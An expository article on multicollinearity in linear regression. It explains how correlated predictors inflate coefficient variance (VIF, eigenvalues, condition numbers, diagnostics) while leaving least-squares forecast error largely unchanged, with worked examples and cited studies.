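# Multicollinearity and prediction: why correlated predictors hurt coefficient estimates and can improve forecasts

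## Coefficients, forecasts and correlated predictors: the basics

Linear regression describes or predicts one quantity, the outcome, as a weighted sum of other quantities, the predictors. The weights are called coefficients. Multicollinearity (collinearity for short) means that there are strong linear relations among the predictors. One predictor rises and falls so closely with another, or with some combination of the others, that it adds almost no new information. Textbooks usually treat multicollinearity as a nuisance because it makes the individual coefficients uncertain, but its effect on forecasts is often much milder.

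Correlated predictors are common in several fields. Macroeconomic series such as output, employment and new orders move together over the business cycle. Returns on different assets move with the overall market. In gene-expression data, which record how active thousands of genes are in each tissue sample, genes that take part in the same process tend to be active together. Cui and Hu (2025), in *Random Subset Averaging*, list these three fields and claim that high correlation undermines the estimation of coefficients but can improve forecasts, because redundant predictors can substitute for one another.

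### Two legs and one height

Richard McElreath's textbook *Statistical Rethinking* (2020) illustrates the problem with a deliberately silly example, and *The Haunted DAG & The Causal Terror*, an online companion to one of its chapters, works through it with full output. The example uses 100 simulated people whose heights average 10 units. Each person's legs are 40 to 50 per cent of their height, and random error makes the left leg differ slightly from the right. The two leg lengths have a correlation of 0.9997.

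A Bayesian regression of height on the lengths of both legs, with wide priors, gives a coefficient of 0.33 for the left leg and 1.66 for the right. Each has a posterior standard deviation of 2.52, which is comparable to an ordinary standard error. The 95 per cent interval for the left leg runs from −4.44 to 5.43, so a longer left leg might go with a much taller person or a much shorter one. A regression on the left leg alone gives a coefficient of 1.99, with a posterior standard deviation of 0.06.

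The two regressions make nearly the same predictions. Each person's legs are nearly equal in length, so predicted height depends mostly on the sum of the two odd coefficients. That sum is 1.99, the same as the sensible coefficient in the one-leg regression. For a person with two legs of length 4.5, the two-leg regression predicts a height of about 9.94 and the one-leg regression about 9.96. The typical gap between actual and fitted height is 0.63 in both.

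Raising the left coefficient by 5 and lowering the right one by 5 would change each prediction by five times the difference between that person's legs. That difference is typically about 0.03, so the prediction would change by around 0.14. This is small next to 0.63, so the data give little reason to prefer one pair of coefficients to the other. *Nonparametric Variable Selection, Clustering and Prediction for High-Dimensional Regression* (2014) gives a more extreme example, in which two nearly identical predictors have no bearing on the outcome. A model that gives them equal and opposite coefficients fits almost exactly as well as the true model, which leaves both out.

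McElreath thinks the computation worked correctly. Almost nobody in the sample has legs that differ noticeably in length, so the data contain almost no information about what one leg's length contributes once the other's is known. He adds that for anyone who only wants to predict height, "this leg model makes fine predictions".

### The regression and its design matrix

Take n observations and K predictors. For observation i, the linear model is

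yᵢ = β₁xᵢ₁ + β₂xᵢ₂ + … + β_K xᵢ_K + eᵢ

where the β's are the true, unknown coefficients and eᵢ is noise with mean zero and variance σ². Stacking the observations gives the compact form y = Xβ + e. Here X is the design matrix, the table of predictor values with one row per observation and one column per predictor.

Ordinary least squares (OLS) picks the coefficients that minimise the sum of squared errors in the sample. The solution has a formula:

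β̂ = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy

The hat marks an estimate. XᵀX is a K-by-K matrix that holds, for every pair of predictors, the sum of their products over the sample. Collinearity affects the coefficient estimates through the inverse of this matrix. Inverting a matrix is like dividing by a number, and a matrix can be close to uninvertible just as a number can be close to zero.

Standardising each predictor, by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, simplifies the algebra. Every column then has mean zero and variance one, and if the outcome is also centred, the regression needs no intercept. The matrix XᵀX becomes n times the correlation matrix R, which has ones on its diagonal and the pairwise correlations elsewhere. With two predictors, the only free entry in R is their correlation ρ.

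### Eigenvalues and the condition number

A scatter plot of two standardised, positively correlated predictors forms an ellipse, long along the diagonal where x₁ and x₂ rise together and thin across it. The eigenvalues of the correlation matrix are the variances of the data along these two directions. Each direction corresponds to a weighted combination of the predictors whose squared weights add up to one.

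For two predictors, the directions are the sum and the difference. The scaled sum (x₁ + x₂)/√2 has variance (1 + 1 + 2ρ)/2 = 1 + ρ, and the scaled difference (x₁ − x₂)/√2 has variance (1 + 1 − 2ρ)/2 = 1 − ρ. If ρ is negative, the difference is the long direction and the sum is the short one. *Correlation Ellipses and Eigenvalues*, a short tutorial on drawing such ellipses, derives the same two directions from the inverse of R, with eigenvalues 1/(1 + ρ) and 1/(1 − ρ). The OLS formula uses this inverse, whose eigenvalue 1/(1 − ρ) grows without limit as ρ approaches one.

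The condition number is the largest eigenvalue divided by the smallest, which here is (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ) for a positive ρ. A large value means the design is ill-conditioned, or nearly singular. Some textbooks use the square root of this ratio instead, so thresholds from different books may not be comparable.

| ρ | Variance along the sum | Variance along the difference | Condition number |
|---|---|---|---|
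| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 1.9 | 0.1 | 19 |
| 0.99 | 1.99 | 0.01 | 199 |
| 0.999 | 1.999 | 0.001 | 1,999 |

For the two legs the figure is somewhere near 6,700.

With more predictors, pairwise correlations become a poor guide to collinearity. If an eleventh predictor is the rescaled sum of ten uncorrelated ones, its correlation with each of them is only 0.32, which would not stand out in a correlation table. Yet the eleventh predictor is redundant because the other ten determine it exactly, so the smallest eigenvalue of the eleven-predictor correlation matrix is zero.

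### Perfect and near collinearity

Collinearity is perfect when one predictor is an exact linear combination of others. An eigenvalue is then zero, XᵀX has no inverse, and infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the sample equally well. *Collinearity*, a chapter of an online regression textbook, has a small data set of this kind, in which x₃ works out as 2x₁ + 4x₂ + 3. Any two of the three predictors will do, and all three choices give identical fitted values:

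- with x₁ and x₂, the coefficients are 0.99 and 1.02
- with x₁ and x₃, they are 0.48 and 0.25
- with x₂ and x₃, they are −0.95 and 0.49

The coefficient of x₂ is about +1 in one regression and about −1 in another. Substituting the formula for x₃ shows why neither is a mistake. In the last regression, x₂ enters directly with a coefficient of −0.95 and again through x₃ with 4 × 0.49, so its total coefficient is 1.02, as before.

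Perfect collinearity is also unavoidable when there are more predictors than observations, because a table with n rows cannot have more than n linearly independent columns. This is usual with gene-expression data.

Near collinearity is the more common case with few predictors. The inverse exists, so OLS has a single solution, but small changes in the data can change the coefficients substantially. Researchers at the University of Michigan recorded the seat position that 38 car drivers chose, along with eight predictors such as age, weight and leg length. *Faraway Linear Models with R*, a set of worked notes on these data, reports a correlation of 0.998 between two of the predictors, height in shoes and height barefoot. The *Collinearity* chapter reports that in the full regression, height in shoes has a coefficient of −2.69 and barefoot height one of +0.60, both with standard errors close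 to 10. No single predictor is statistically significant, although the eight together are highly significant and explain 69 per cent of the variation in seat position. In the same chapter, adding a moderate amount of random noise to the data changed the coefficient of barefoot height to −0.12, while the fitted seat positions stayed much the same.

### Inference and prediction

People run regressions for inference or prediction. Inference means estimating a coefficient, which is how much the outcome differs when one predictor differs by one unit and the others stay fixed. Prediction means estimating the outcome from the values of all the predictors. Morris and Lieberman (2018), in *Multicollinearity's Effect on Regression Prediction Accuracy with Real Data Structures*, consider the common textbook advice to avoid multicollinearity separately for each purpose (they call inference "explanation").

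The clause about the others staying fixed is easy to overlook, and it changes the meaning of a coefficient whenever the list of predictors changes. *The Haunted DAG & The Causal Terror* has a real example, the energy content of milk in different species. With fat as the only predictor, and all variables standardised, its coefficient is 0.86 with an error of 0.09. Once lactose, which falls as fat rises, joins the regression, the coefficient of fat drops to 0.25 with an error of 0.20. The first number describes how energy differs between fattier and leaner milks in general. The second compares milks that differ in fat and have the same lactose, and there are few of those. (Neither is a causal effect without further assumptions about how the variables influence each other.)

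A forecaster can usually ignore multicollinearity. *Correlation, causation and forecasting*, a section of a forecasting textbook, explains that a forecast does not require separating the effects of the predictors. It gives two exceptions. The first is a scenario forecast, where someone sets the predictors to chosen values and has to respect the relations between them. The second is a historical analysis of how much each predictor contributed, which is inference rather than forecasting.

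### Bias, variance and forecast error

An estimate depends on the particular sample drawn. Its bias is the difference between its average over many hypothetical samples and the true value, and its variance measures how widely it spreads around that average. Its average squared error is the squared bias plus the variance.

A simulation in the *Collinearity* chapter draws 2,500 samples of ten observations, with two predictors whose correlation is 0.94, and fits OLS to each sample. The true coefficient of the first predictor is 3. The estimates average 2.96, so there is no sign of bias, but their standard deviation is 1.63, and some are negative. With nearly uncorrelated predictors, the standard deviation is 0.55.

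For forecasts, the standard measure is the mean squared forecast error (MSFE): the average squared gap between forecast and outcome on data that played no part in the fitting. Under the linear model it has a simple breakdown for a new observation:

expected squared forecast error = σ² + (bias of the forecast)² + variance of the forecast

The noise in a new outcome is independent of the sample used to estimate the coefficients, so the terms add. No method can remove σ². The other two terms are the estimation error, the part of forecast error that comes from estimating the coefficients.

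The condition about fresh data matters because OLS fits some of the noise in its sample, which lowers the in-sample error. In the same simulation, the noise variance is 25, but the average squared error within the samples is 17.7. With ten observations and three coefficients, including the intercept, the expected in-sample figure is seven tenths of 25, or 17.5, whatever the correlation between the predictors. The chapter cites the match between its correlated and uncorrelated designs, 17.72 against 17.71, as a sign that collinearity does not harm prediction, but the two figures would have matched even if forecasts had been much less accurate in one design than in the other. The 0.63 in the leg example is also an in-sample figure, so it shows a good fit and is only indirect evidence of good forecasts.

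Some studies measure forecast error against the noise-free outcome Xβ instead of y, as Cui and Hu do in their loss function. This leaves out σ² and makes differences between methods look larger. If σ² is 1 and a better method cuts the estimation error from 0.10 to 0.05, the noise-free measure falls by 50 per cent and the MSFE by under 5 per cent.

### Notation and a running example

Throughout, n is the number of observations, K the number of predictors, ρ a correlation and σ² the noise variance. For methods that fit regressions to subsets of the predictors, k is the number of predictors in the subset. When predictors are selected at random, q is the probability that a given predictor is included.

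One small model is enough for most of the calculations:

y = x₁ + x₂ + e

Both true coefficients equal 1, and the noise variance σ² is 1. The two predictors are standardised, with sample correlation ρ and n = 100, so XᵀX is 100 times their correlation matrix and has eigenvalues 100(1 + ρ) and 100(1 − ρ). Because the coefficients are equal, the outcome depends on the predictors only through their sum, which is the direction in which positively correlated predictors vary most.

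## Why correlation between predictors makes coefficients uncertain

In the running example, the coefficient of x₁ depends only on the part of x₁ that x₂ cannot account for. A regression of x₁ on x₂ has fitted values ρx₂, and the remainder, x₁ − ρx₂, has variance 1 − ρ². Regressing y on this remainder alone gives exactly the coefficient that x₁ gets in the full regression. The variance of an OLS slope on a single predictor is σ² divided by n times the predictor's variance, so

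Var(β̂₁) = σ² / (n(1 − ρ²))

With n = 100 and σ² = 1, the standard error (the square root of this variance) is 0.10 when ρ = 0. When ρ = 0.99, the remainder has a variance of 0.02 and the standard error rises to 0.71. The true coefficient on x₁ is 1, so if the noise is normally distributed, the estimate will be negative in about 8 per cent of samples.

### The variance inflation factor

With more predictors, Rⱼ² takes the place of ρ². It is the share of predictor j's variance that a regression on all the other predictors explains:

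Var(β̂ⱼ) = (σ²/n) × 1/(1 − Rⱼ²)

The last factor, the variance inflation factor (VIF), is how many times larger the coefficient's variance is than it would be if predictor j were uncorrelated with the others. In the running example, the VIF is about 50 at ρ = 0.99. The standard error grows with the square root of the VIF, so it rose sevenfold. For the two legs, the correlation implies a VIF of about 1,670, so the standard error should grow about 41-fold. The uncertainty about the left leg's coefficient actually grew 42-fold when the right leg was added to the regression.

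Sharma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The limits of interpretability in multiple linear regression*, derive the VIFs as the diagonal entries of the inverse of the correlation matrix. They add that the formula treats the predictor values as fixed and assumes the linear model is true, a qualification that textbooks often skip. If the model is only an approximation, the coefficients also shift with the predictor values in the sample, and the formula gives a lower bound on their total variance.

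One data set that Sharma and colleagues use describes 21,263 superconducting materials by 81 features of their chemical composition. The outcome is the temperature below which each material loses its electrical resistance. One feature, a weighted mean of atomic radius, has a variance inflation factor (VIF) of around 10,000 and also one of the largest coefficients. The mean and the geometric mean of atomic mass are nearly the same quantity, yet their coefficients have opposite signs. The signs stayed opposite when the researchers raised the sample from 810 materials to 16,200 and the error bars shrank, so sampling noise can't be the whole explanation. An arithmetic mean exceeds a geometric mean by more when the atoms in a compound differ more in mass, so the opposite coefficients may partly measure the effect of that spread. Sharma and colleagues conclude that neither coefficient is a usable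 measure of a feature's importance, which seems right whether or not the coefficients reflect the spread.

### What the data can and cannot pin down

The errors in the two estimates of the running example have a correlation of −ρ. At ρ = 0.99, a sample that puts β̂₁ too high almost always puts β̂₂ too low by about the same amount. The errors largely cancel in the sum of the estimates and add up in the difference:

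Var(β̂₁ + β̂₂) = 2σ² / (n(1 + ρ))

Var(β̂₁ − β̂₂) = 2σ² / (n(1 − ρ))

| ρ | VIF | Standard error of one coefficient | Of the sum | Of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 0.71 | 0.10 | 1.41 |
| 0.999 | 500 | 2.24 | 0.10 | 4.47 |

At ρ = 0.99, the data put the sum of the coefficients at 2, give or take 0.2, but barely constrain how it is divided between them. Estimates of 1.7 and 0.3 would be unsurprising, as would 0.4 and 1.6. The sum is the effect of raising both predictors by one unit together, and the sample has many cases where both are high or both are low. The difference between the coefficients is the effect of raising x₁ by one unit while lowering x₂ by one. The gap between the predictors has a standard deviation of only 0.14, so the sample contains nothing close to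 that change.

A single observation of the right kind would help a great deal. Suppose someone could add one case with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1. The standard error of the difference would drop from 1.41 to 0.82, and that of each coefficient from 0.71 to 0.41. Getting the same improvement from more data of the old kind would take about 200 extra observations. (The difficulty is that a gap of 2 is 14 standard deviations, so such a case would have to come from an experiment or from some break in the usual pattern.)

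### More than two predictors

The same split works for any number of predictors, with the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix in place of 1 + ρ and 1 − ρ. Applying the weights that define the direction of eigenvalue λⱼ to the estimated coefficients gives a combination whose variance is

σ² / (nλⱼ)

The estimates along different directions are uncorrelated, so the variance of any combination of coefficients, including a single coefficient, is a weighted sum of the variances along these directions. One near-zero eigenvalue therefore makes every coefficient with appreciable weight in its direction very uncertain. The eigenvalues add up to K, so when correlation shrinks some of them, others must grow, and the estimates along the directions with larger eigenvalues become more precise.

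Tsao (2017), in *Estimable group effects for strongly correlated variables in linear models*, looks for combinations that gain in this way and that also mean something to a researcher, which eigenvector combinations often don't. He starts with predictors that all have the same positive correlation with one another. The average of their coefficients is then the combination that OLS estimates best, and its variance falls as the correlation rises. With eight predictors, scaled so that a single coefficient has a variance of 1 when they are uncorrelated, the figures are:

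| Correlation | Variance of the average coefficient | Variance of one coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.125 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.028 | 1.8 |
| 0.9 | 0.017 | 8.8 |
| 0.999 | 0.016 | 875 |

Tsao proves that as predictors approach perfect correlation, the average of their coefficients is the only weighted combination (with weights whose absolute values add up to one) whose estimate keeps a finite variance. Every other combination depends on some difference between the predictors, and those differences disappear from the data.

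The result holds only when the predictors are positively correlated and have similar spreads. If the spreads differ, the average that can be estimated precisely is one that weights each coefficient by its predictor's standard deviation. In a simulation with 15 observations and ten predictors, some of them almost perfectly correlated, Tsao doubled the units of one member of a correlated pair. The plain average of the pair's coefficients had a variance of 48, while the weighted average had a variance of 0.02. In another run, he reversed the sign of one member of a pair, and both averages were estimated poorly because averaging the coefficients then amounts to taking their original difference. Reversing the sign again fixes this. Coefficients of predictors outside the correlated groups were estimated about as precisely as before.

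*Group least squares regression for linear models with strongly correlated predictor variables* (2018) recommends testing the effect of a group of correlated predictors as a whole instead of interpreting each coefficient, and keeping or dropping the whole group when selecting variables.

### Two exponents and their ratio

Economists who study research productivity face the same problem. In a common model, the growth rate of productivity is proportional to research effort raised to one power (the effort exponent), divided by current productivity raised to another (the difficulty exponent). A high difficulty exponent means that new ideas get harder to find as productivity rises. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) examine what can be learned about both exponents from US data covering 1948 to 2014.

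Over that period, productivity and the number of researchers both grew fairly steadily, and the correlation between the two series is 0.974, which makes the factor 1 − ρ² about 0.05. Erdil and colleagues treat this factor as reducing the effective sample size, so the 67 yearly observations provide about as much information as three independent ones for separating the two exponents.

The ratio of the exponents can be estimated if growth is steady, because the effort exponent times the growth rate of effort must then equal the difficulty exponent times the growth rate of productivity. Productivity grew by 1.41 per cent a year and research effort by 5.15 per cent, so the ratio of the effort exponent to the difficulty exponent is about 0.27. An effort exponent of 1 with a difficulty exponent of 3.7 would fit, and so would 2 with 7.3.

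When Erdil and colleagues fitted a fuller model with random shocks, they estimated the effort exponent at 1.33 with a standard error of 0.82, and the difficulty exponent at 5.42 with a standard error of 2.51. The ratio of effort to difficulty exponents was 0.25. They then refitted the model to 100 resampled versions of the data, and in six of these the effort exponent was negative, which would mean that more research slows progress. The standard error of the ratio is 0.056 if those six cases are excluded, but has no finite value if they are included. The ratio is therefore well determined only if we already assume that research effort raises productivity, and these data alone are weak evidence for that.

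### Sample size and VIF cut-offs

A high VIF does not necessarily mean that a coefficient is estimated imprecisely, so the fixed cutoffs many applied researchers use, typically 4, 5 or 10, can mislead. The VIF is one of several factors in the variance formula, and a large n or a small σ² can offset it. In the running example, about 5,000 observations at ρ = 0.99 give the same standard error, 0.10, as 100 observations at ρ = 0, even though the VIF is about 50.

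van der Lubbe, Valderas and Kontopantelis (2026), in *The effect of collinearity and sample size on linear regression results*, tested this over a wide range. They simulated regressions with six predictors, varying n from 100 to 100,000 and the VIF of the main predictor from 1 to 50, and drew 1,000 data sets for each combination. The main coefficient had a true value of 2. Its 95 per cent confidence intervals contained that value about 95 per cent of the time in every setting, because the intervals widen along with the actual uncertainty. The size of the errors varied enormously. At a VIF of 50, the mean absolute error was 0.99 with 100 observations and 0.03 with 100,000.

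The variance formula predicts both figures closely (1.02 and 0.03), so the simulation is mainly a check on known theory. It is more useful for measuring practical precision, defined as the chance that the whole confidence interval lies within 0.189 of the true value. This margin was set so that the chance would be 80 per cent with 1,000 observations and no collinearity. The chance fell to zero at a VIF of 3 with 1,000 observations, at 15 with 5,000, and at 30 with 10,000. In all three cases, the VIF divided by the number of observations is 0.003. For a given noise variance and spread of the predictor, precision depends on this ratio, so a cut-off based on the VIF alone fails to account for sample size.

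Kalnins and Praitis Hill argue in *The Myths of the VIF* that a misspecified regression can produce false positives even when every VIF is below the usual thresholds. They accept that high VIFs can be harmless, but only if the standard assumptions of the regression all hold.

### Dropping a predictor to lower the VIF

Analysts usually respond to a high VIF by removing one of the correlated predictors. In the running example at ρ = 0.99, removing x₂ lowers the VIF of x₁ from 50 to 1 and its standard error from 0.71 to 0.10. But the coefficient of x₁ now averages 1.99 because it includes nearly all of the effect of x₂, so it is a precise but biased estimate of the effect of x₁ with x₂ held fixed. In general, dropping x₂ shifts the coefficient of x₁ by ρβ₂.

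Sometimes the trade is worth making. Working through the squared bias and the variance shows that dropping x₂ gives a more accurate coefficient for x₁ when the true β₂ is smaller in absolute value than the standard error of its own estimate, here 0.71. In the running example β₂ is 1, so x₂ should stay. The rule is hard to apply because β₂ is unknown, and the VIF contains no information about it. (Whether dropping x₂ would harm a forecast is a separate question.)

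van der Lubbe and colleagues repeated their simulation with all six predictors correlated, then left out one whose true coefficient was 3. Even at a VIF of about 1.1, the chance of an interval within the chosen margin was zero. The pairwise correlations in that setting are only 0.18, but they are enough to shift the main coefficient by about 0.31, well beyond the margin of 0.189, and no amount of data would remove the shift. The researchers describe this as collinearity amplifying a bias. It would be more exact to blame the omission together with the correlation, since leaving out an uncorrelated predictor causes no bias at all. Their advice follows either way: removing predictors only to reduce the VIF is rarely a good idea. Kalnins and Praitis Hill, in *The VIF Score. What is it Good For?*, also note that omitting variables lowers VIFs, so a researcher can satisfy a threshold by making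 the model worse.

### Diagnostics and their critics

A VIF shows that a predictor is nearly redundant but not which other predictors are involved. Belsley and Klema (1974), in *Detecting and Assessing the Problems Caused by Multicollinearity*, proposed a fuller diagnosis based on the singular values of the design matrix, which are the square roots of the eigenvalues of XᵀX. They split each coefficient's variance into parts from each singular value to find out which coefficients a very small singular value affects. In the running example at ρ = 0.99, the VIF of 50.25 consists of 0.25 from the sum direction and 50 from the difference direction, so the smaller singular value accounts for 99.5 per cent of each coefficient's variance.

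Belsley and Klema call collinearity harmful when a singular value is small and accounts for a high share of the variance of at least two coefficients. They show why both conditions are needed with a five-column matrix whose fifth column is exactly twice the fourth, and both are unrelated to the other three. The smallest singular value accounts for all of the variance of the fourth and fifth coefficients and at most 0.5 per cent of the variance of the others. A different singular value accounts for more than 97 per cent of the variance of each of the first three coefficients, but this does not count as harmful because that singular value is not small and those variances are low.

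Belsley and Klema take their standard for a "small" singular value from numerical computing. If the data are accurate to three digits, the largest singular value can be up to about 1,000 times the smallest before the solution loses all meaning. In the running example at ρ = 0.99, the ratio is only 14, so the smallest singular value would not count as small, even though correlation has multiplied the standard errors by seven. The standard identifies regressions whose results are close to meaningless, but much milder collinearity can still leave a coefficient too uncertain to use. Belsley and Klema also recognise that when noise is low, even severe collinearity can be harmless in practice.

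Half a century later, there is still no standard procedure for diagnosing collinearity. *Multicollinearity diagnosis in generalized linear models* (García-García, Bazán Guzmán and Salmerón-Gómez, 2026) reviewed 120 applications of ridge-type methods to models that extend linear regression to outcomes such as counts and yes-or-no answers. Researchers use these methods to deal with collinearity, yet eight of the studies reported no check for it, and another eleven relied only on pairwise correlations or VIFs. The condition number was the most common measure, but the studies differed in how they scaled the data before computing it and whether they included the intercept. The intercept matters because a predictor that varies little relative to its average, such as a calendar year, is almost a constant and so nearly collinear with the intercept, a problem that neither VIFs nor pairwise correlations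 can detect.

The economist Gary Smith, in *The Trouble with Multicollinearity Measures*, doubts that any choice of scaling would settle the matter. He argues that a researcher can write the same regression in many equivalent ways, with identical fitted values, and that nearly all collinearity measures change with the way it is written. In his example, a household's consumption depends on its current income and its permanent income, meaning its long-run level. Transitory income is the difference between the two, so any two of the three variables can serve as predictors. In the data Smith uses, the correlation is 0.94 between current and permanent income, 0.72 between current and transitory income, and 0.45 between permanent and transitory income.

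Suppose the aim is to estimate how consumption responds to transitory income when permanent income stays fixed. The regression can include permanent income and either current or transitory income, and the estimate and its standard error will be the same. A researcher who uses current income will attribute the imprecision to its high correlation with permanent income, while one who uses transitory income will attribute it to how little that predictor varies. For a predictor in its original units, the denominator of the variance formula includes the product of the predictor's variance, sⱼ², and 1 − Rⱼ². Rewriting the model can raise one and lower the other without changing their product.

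In Smith's most striking case, which uses chemical data on acetylene production, centring and rescaling the predictors cut one VIF from over 2 million to about 1,760 without changing the variance of the corresponding estimate. Similarly, replacing the predictors in the running example with x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ lowers every VIF to 1, but the effect of x₁ alone remains just as uncertain.

A simpler version of the problem arises when indicators represent the groups in a categorical predictor. Statistical Horizons, a company that teaches statistics courses, describes a sample in which 45 per cent of people have never married, 45 per cent are married and 10 per cent were formerly married. If the formerly married are the reference group, the indicators for the other two groups have VIFs of at least 3. If the married are the reference group and there are no other predictors, the VIFs are about 1.1.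 The joint test of whether marital status matters gives the same result with either reference group.

Smith's criticism is strongest against using a collinearity measure to choose an estimation method. It is weaker against using the VIF to describe why a particular coefficient is uncertain, provided the researcher has a reason to care about only that coefficient. He proposes specifying the predictor values at which the model will be used, then judging the data by how accurately the regression forecasts the outcome at those values.

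## Why the forecasts of the same regression need not suffer

Judged by its forecasts, as Smith recommends, the regression in the running example does well even at ρ = 0.99. Let a and b be the errors in the two estimated coefficients. The forecast for a new case is then off by ax₁ + bx₂, which equals

½(a + b)(x₁ + x₂) + ½(a − b)(x₁ − x₂)

The second term multiplies the badly estimated difference between the coefficients by the gap between the predictors, which, as with the two legs, is tiny in any new case that resembles the sample. With n = 100 and σ² = 1, the average squared errors are:

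| ρ | Variance of a − b | Average of (x₁ − x₂)² | Error from the difference | Error from the sum | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 2 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 0.99 | 2 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 0.999 | 20 | 0.002 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The fourth column is a quarter of the product of the two before it. It stays constant because, as ρ rises, the variance of a − b grows exactly as fast as the gap shrinks. The same happens with any number of predictors. Along a direction with eigenvalue λ, the estimate has variance σ²/(nλ), and it adds λ times that, or σ²/n, to the expected squared forecast error. K directions therefore add σ²K/n in total. In the running example, the MSFE is 1.02 at every ρ, of which 1.00 is noise.

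The variance of individual forecasts does change. At x₁ = x₂ = 1, it falls from 0.02 when ρ = 0 to 0.01 when ρ = 0.99. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, it rises from 0.02 to 2. The average variance stays the same because points like the second practically never occur when ρ = 0.99.

### Recombining the predictors

The table assumes that new cases have exactly the same correlation as the sample. A more general argument requires neither this assumption nor eigenvalues.

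Replacing the K predictors with K weighted sums of them leaves the OLS forecasts unchanged, as long as the original predictors can be recovered from those sums. In matrix form, the design matrix X becomes XA for some invertible matrix A. The OLS coefficients become A⁻¹β̂, and the forecast for a new case x is (xA)(A⁻¹β̂) = xβ̂, as before. The old and new predictors produce the same set of possible fits, so the least-squares fit is also the same.

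Correlated predictors are themselves a recombination of uncorrelated ones. Take two uncorrelated standardised variables, z₁ and z₂, and set

x₁ = z₁ and x₂ = ρz₁ + √(1 − ρ²) z₂

Suppose z₁ and z₂ are uncorrelated predictors with unit variance, and let x₁ = z₁ and x₂ = ρz₁ + √(1 − ρ²)z₂, so that x₁ and x₂ have correlation ρ. At ρ = 0.99, x₂ is 0.99z₁ + 0.14z₂. A least-squares regression on the x's gives the same forecasts as one on the z's, although the x's have a VIF of 50 and the z's have a VIF of 1.

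In terms of the z's, the outcome at ρ = 0.99 is 1.99z₁ + 0.14z₂ + e, whereas in the running example with ρ = 0 both uncorrelated predictors have a coefficient of 1. This difference does not affect the estimation error of OLS, (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀe, because the true coefficients do not appear in it. If z₁ and z₂ have the same joint distribution in both cases, as they do when the predictors are normal, the expected forecast error is the same at ρ = 0.99 as at ρ = 0.

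### The size of the error

Rosset and Tibshirani (2017), in *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression*, separate the error of forecasts at the sample's own predictor values from the error at newly drawn ones. If the linear model is correct, the estimation error in the old places is σ²K/n, whatever the design. New places add to this, because the sample never reproduces the population's variances and correlations exactly. For normally distributed predictors and a regression without an intercept, the addition is

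(σ²K/n) × (K + 1)/(n − K − 1)

and the two parts sum to

σ²K/(n − K − 1)

Let Σ be the population covariance matrix of the predictors. If the predictors are normal, the average of (XᵀX)⁻¹ over repeated samples is Σ⁻¹/(n − K − 1). Averaging over new cases multiplies this by Σ, which cancels Σ⁻¹ and leaves the identity matrix divided by n − K − 1. Its diagonal adds up to K/(n − K − 1), which does not depend on the correlations between the predictors.

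In the running example, the formula gives 2/97, or 0.0206. The number of predictors matters far more than their correlation. With n = 100 and σ² = 1, ten predictors give an estimation error of 0.11, and fifty give 1.02, which roughly doubles the MSFE. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (2019) shows that in large samples, as K/n approaches a fixed ratio γ below one, the error tends to σ²γ/(1 − γ), which also has no term for correlation.

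These are averages over samples. For a particular sample, *Cross-validation* (2021) shows that predicting at new predictor values, rather than those in the sample, adds σ²/n times (tr(Σ̂⁻¹Σ) − K) to the error, where Σ̂ and Σ are the sample and population covariance matrices and tr is the sum of the diagonal. The trace equals K when the two matrices are equal. The added error depends on the mismatch between them, so strong correlations do no harm if both matrices have them.

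Collinearity, then, neither harms nor improves the forecasts of plain OLS. In *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares*, Mourtada (2019) compares methods by their worst-case error over all possible true coefficients. If the linear model is correct, no method beats OLS by this standard, for any distribution of the predictors under which OLS can be estimated. The worst-case error is also at least σ²K/(n − K + 1) for every distribution. With 100 observations and ten predictors, this lower bound is 0.110σ², against 0.112σ² for normal predictors, so no pattern of correlations could make OLS much more accurate. A method that does better than OLS with correlated predictors has to exploit something about the coefficients, such as their being small or similar.

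Correlation between the predictors can raise R² without improving the forecasts. In the running example, the variance of x₁ + x₂ is 2 when ρ = 0 and 3.98 when ρ = 0.99, so the predictors explain 67 per cent of the outcome's variance in the first case and 80 per cent in the second. The MSFE is the same in both cases, and R² is higher in the second only because the outcome varies more.

### What the argument assumes

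The most important assumption is that new cases come from the same distribution as the sample. If the gap between x₁ and x₂ widens after estimation, the large error in the estimated difference between their coefficients is no longer multiplied by a small number, which can make forecasts worse (see the next section).

The comparison between high and low correlation also requires the linear model to be correct, although recombining the predictors leaves OLS forecasts unchanged either way. Suppose the outcome also contains c·x₁x₂, and the regression omits this product. With normal predictors and an intercept, the omission adds c²(1 + ρ²) to the MSFE even in an unlimited sample, so this added error doubles as ρ goes from 0 to 1.

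Perfect collinearity does not harm forecasts if it also holds in the population, because the redundant predictor can be dropped. It can harm them when the sample is perfectly collinear and new cases are not. Mourtada excludes distributions where this can happen, because the sample then contains no information about one direction in which new cases vary. For example, if a yes-or-no predictor is "yes" for 2 per cent of cases, it will be "no" throughout in about 13 per cent of samples of 100, and its coefficient cannot be estimated from those samples.

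Numerical precision is rarely a problem now. Ordinary software carries about 16 significant digits, and a regression with a condition number of 50,000 loses roughly five of them.

Forecast error also depends on the shape of the predictors' distribution. Correlated predictors can always be transformed into uncorrelated ones, but unless they are normal, the transformed predictors may have a different distribution from the uncorrelated ones they are compared with. Rosset and Tibshirani simulated 100 observations on 50 predictors, in five blocks with correlations of 0.9 within each. Their formula was extremely accurate for normal predictors and very accurate for uniform ones. With long-tailed predictors, the actual error was quite a bit higher than the formula implied.

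Tipton (2026), in *Designing for Prediction*, measures the same problem through leverage, which is how strongly an observation pulls the fitted line towards itself. Forecasts are most accurate when all observations have equal leverage, and her efficiency factor is 1 in that case. With 100 observations and ten predictors, she reports these values:

- collinear normal predictors: 0.979
- skewed predictors: 0.749
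- skewed and collinear predictors: 0.549

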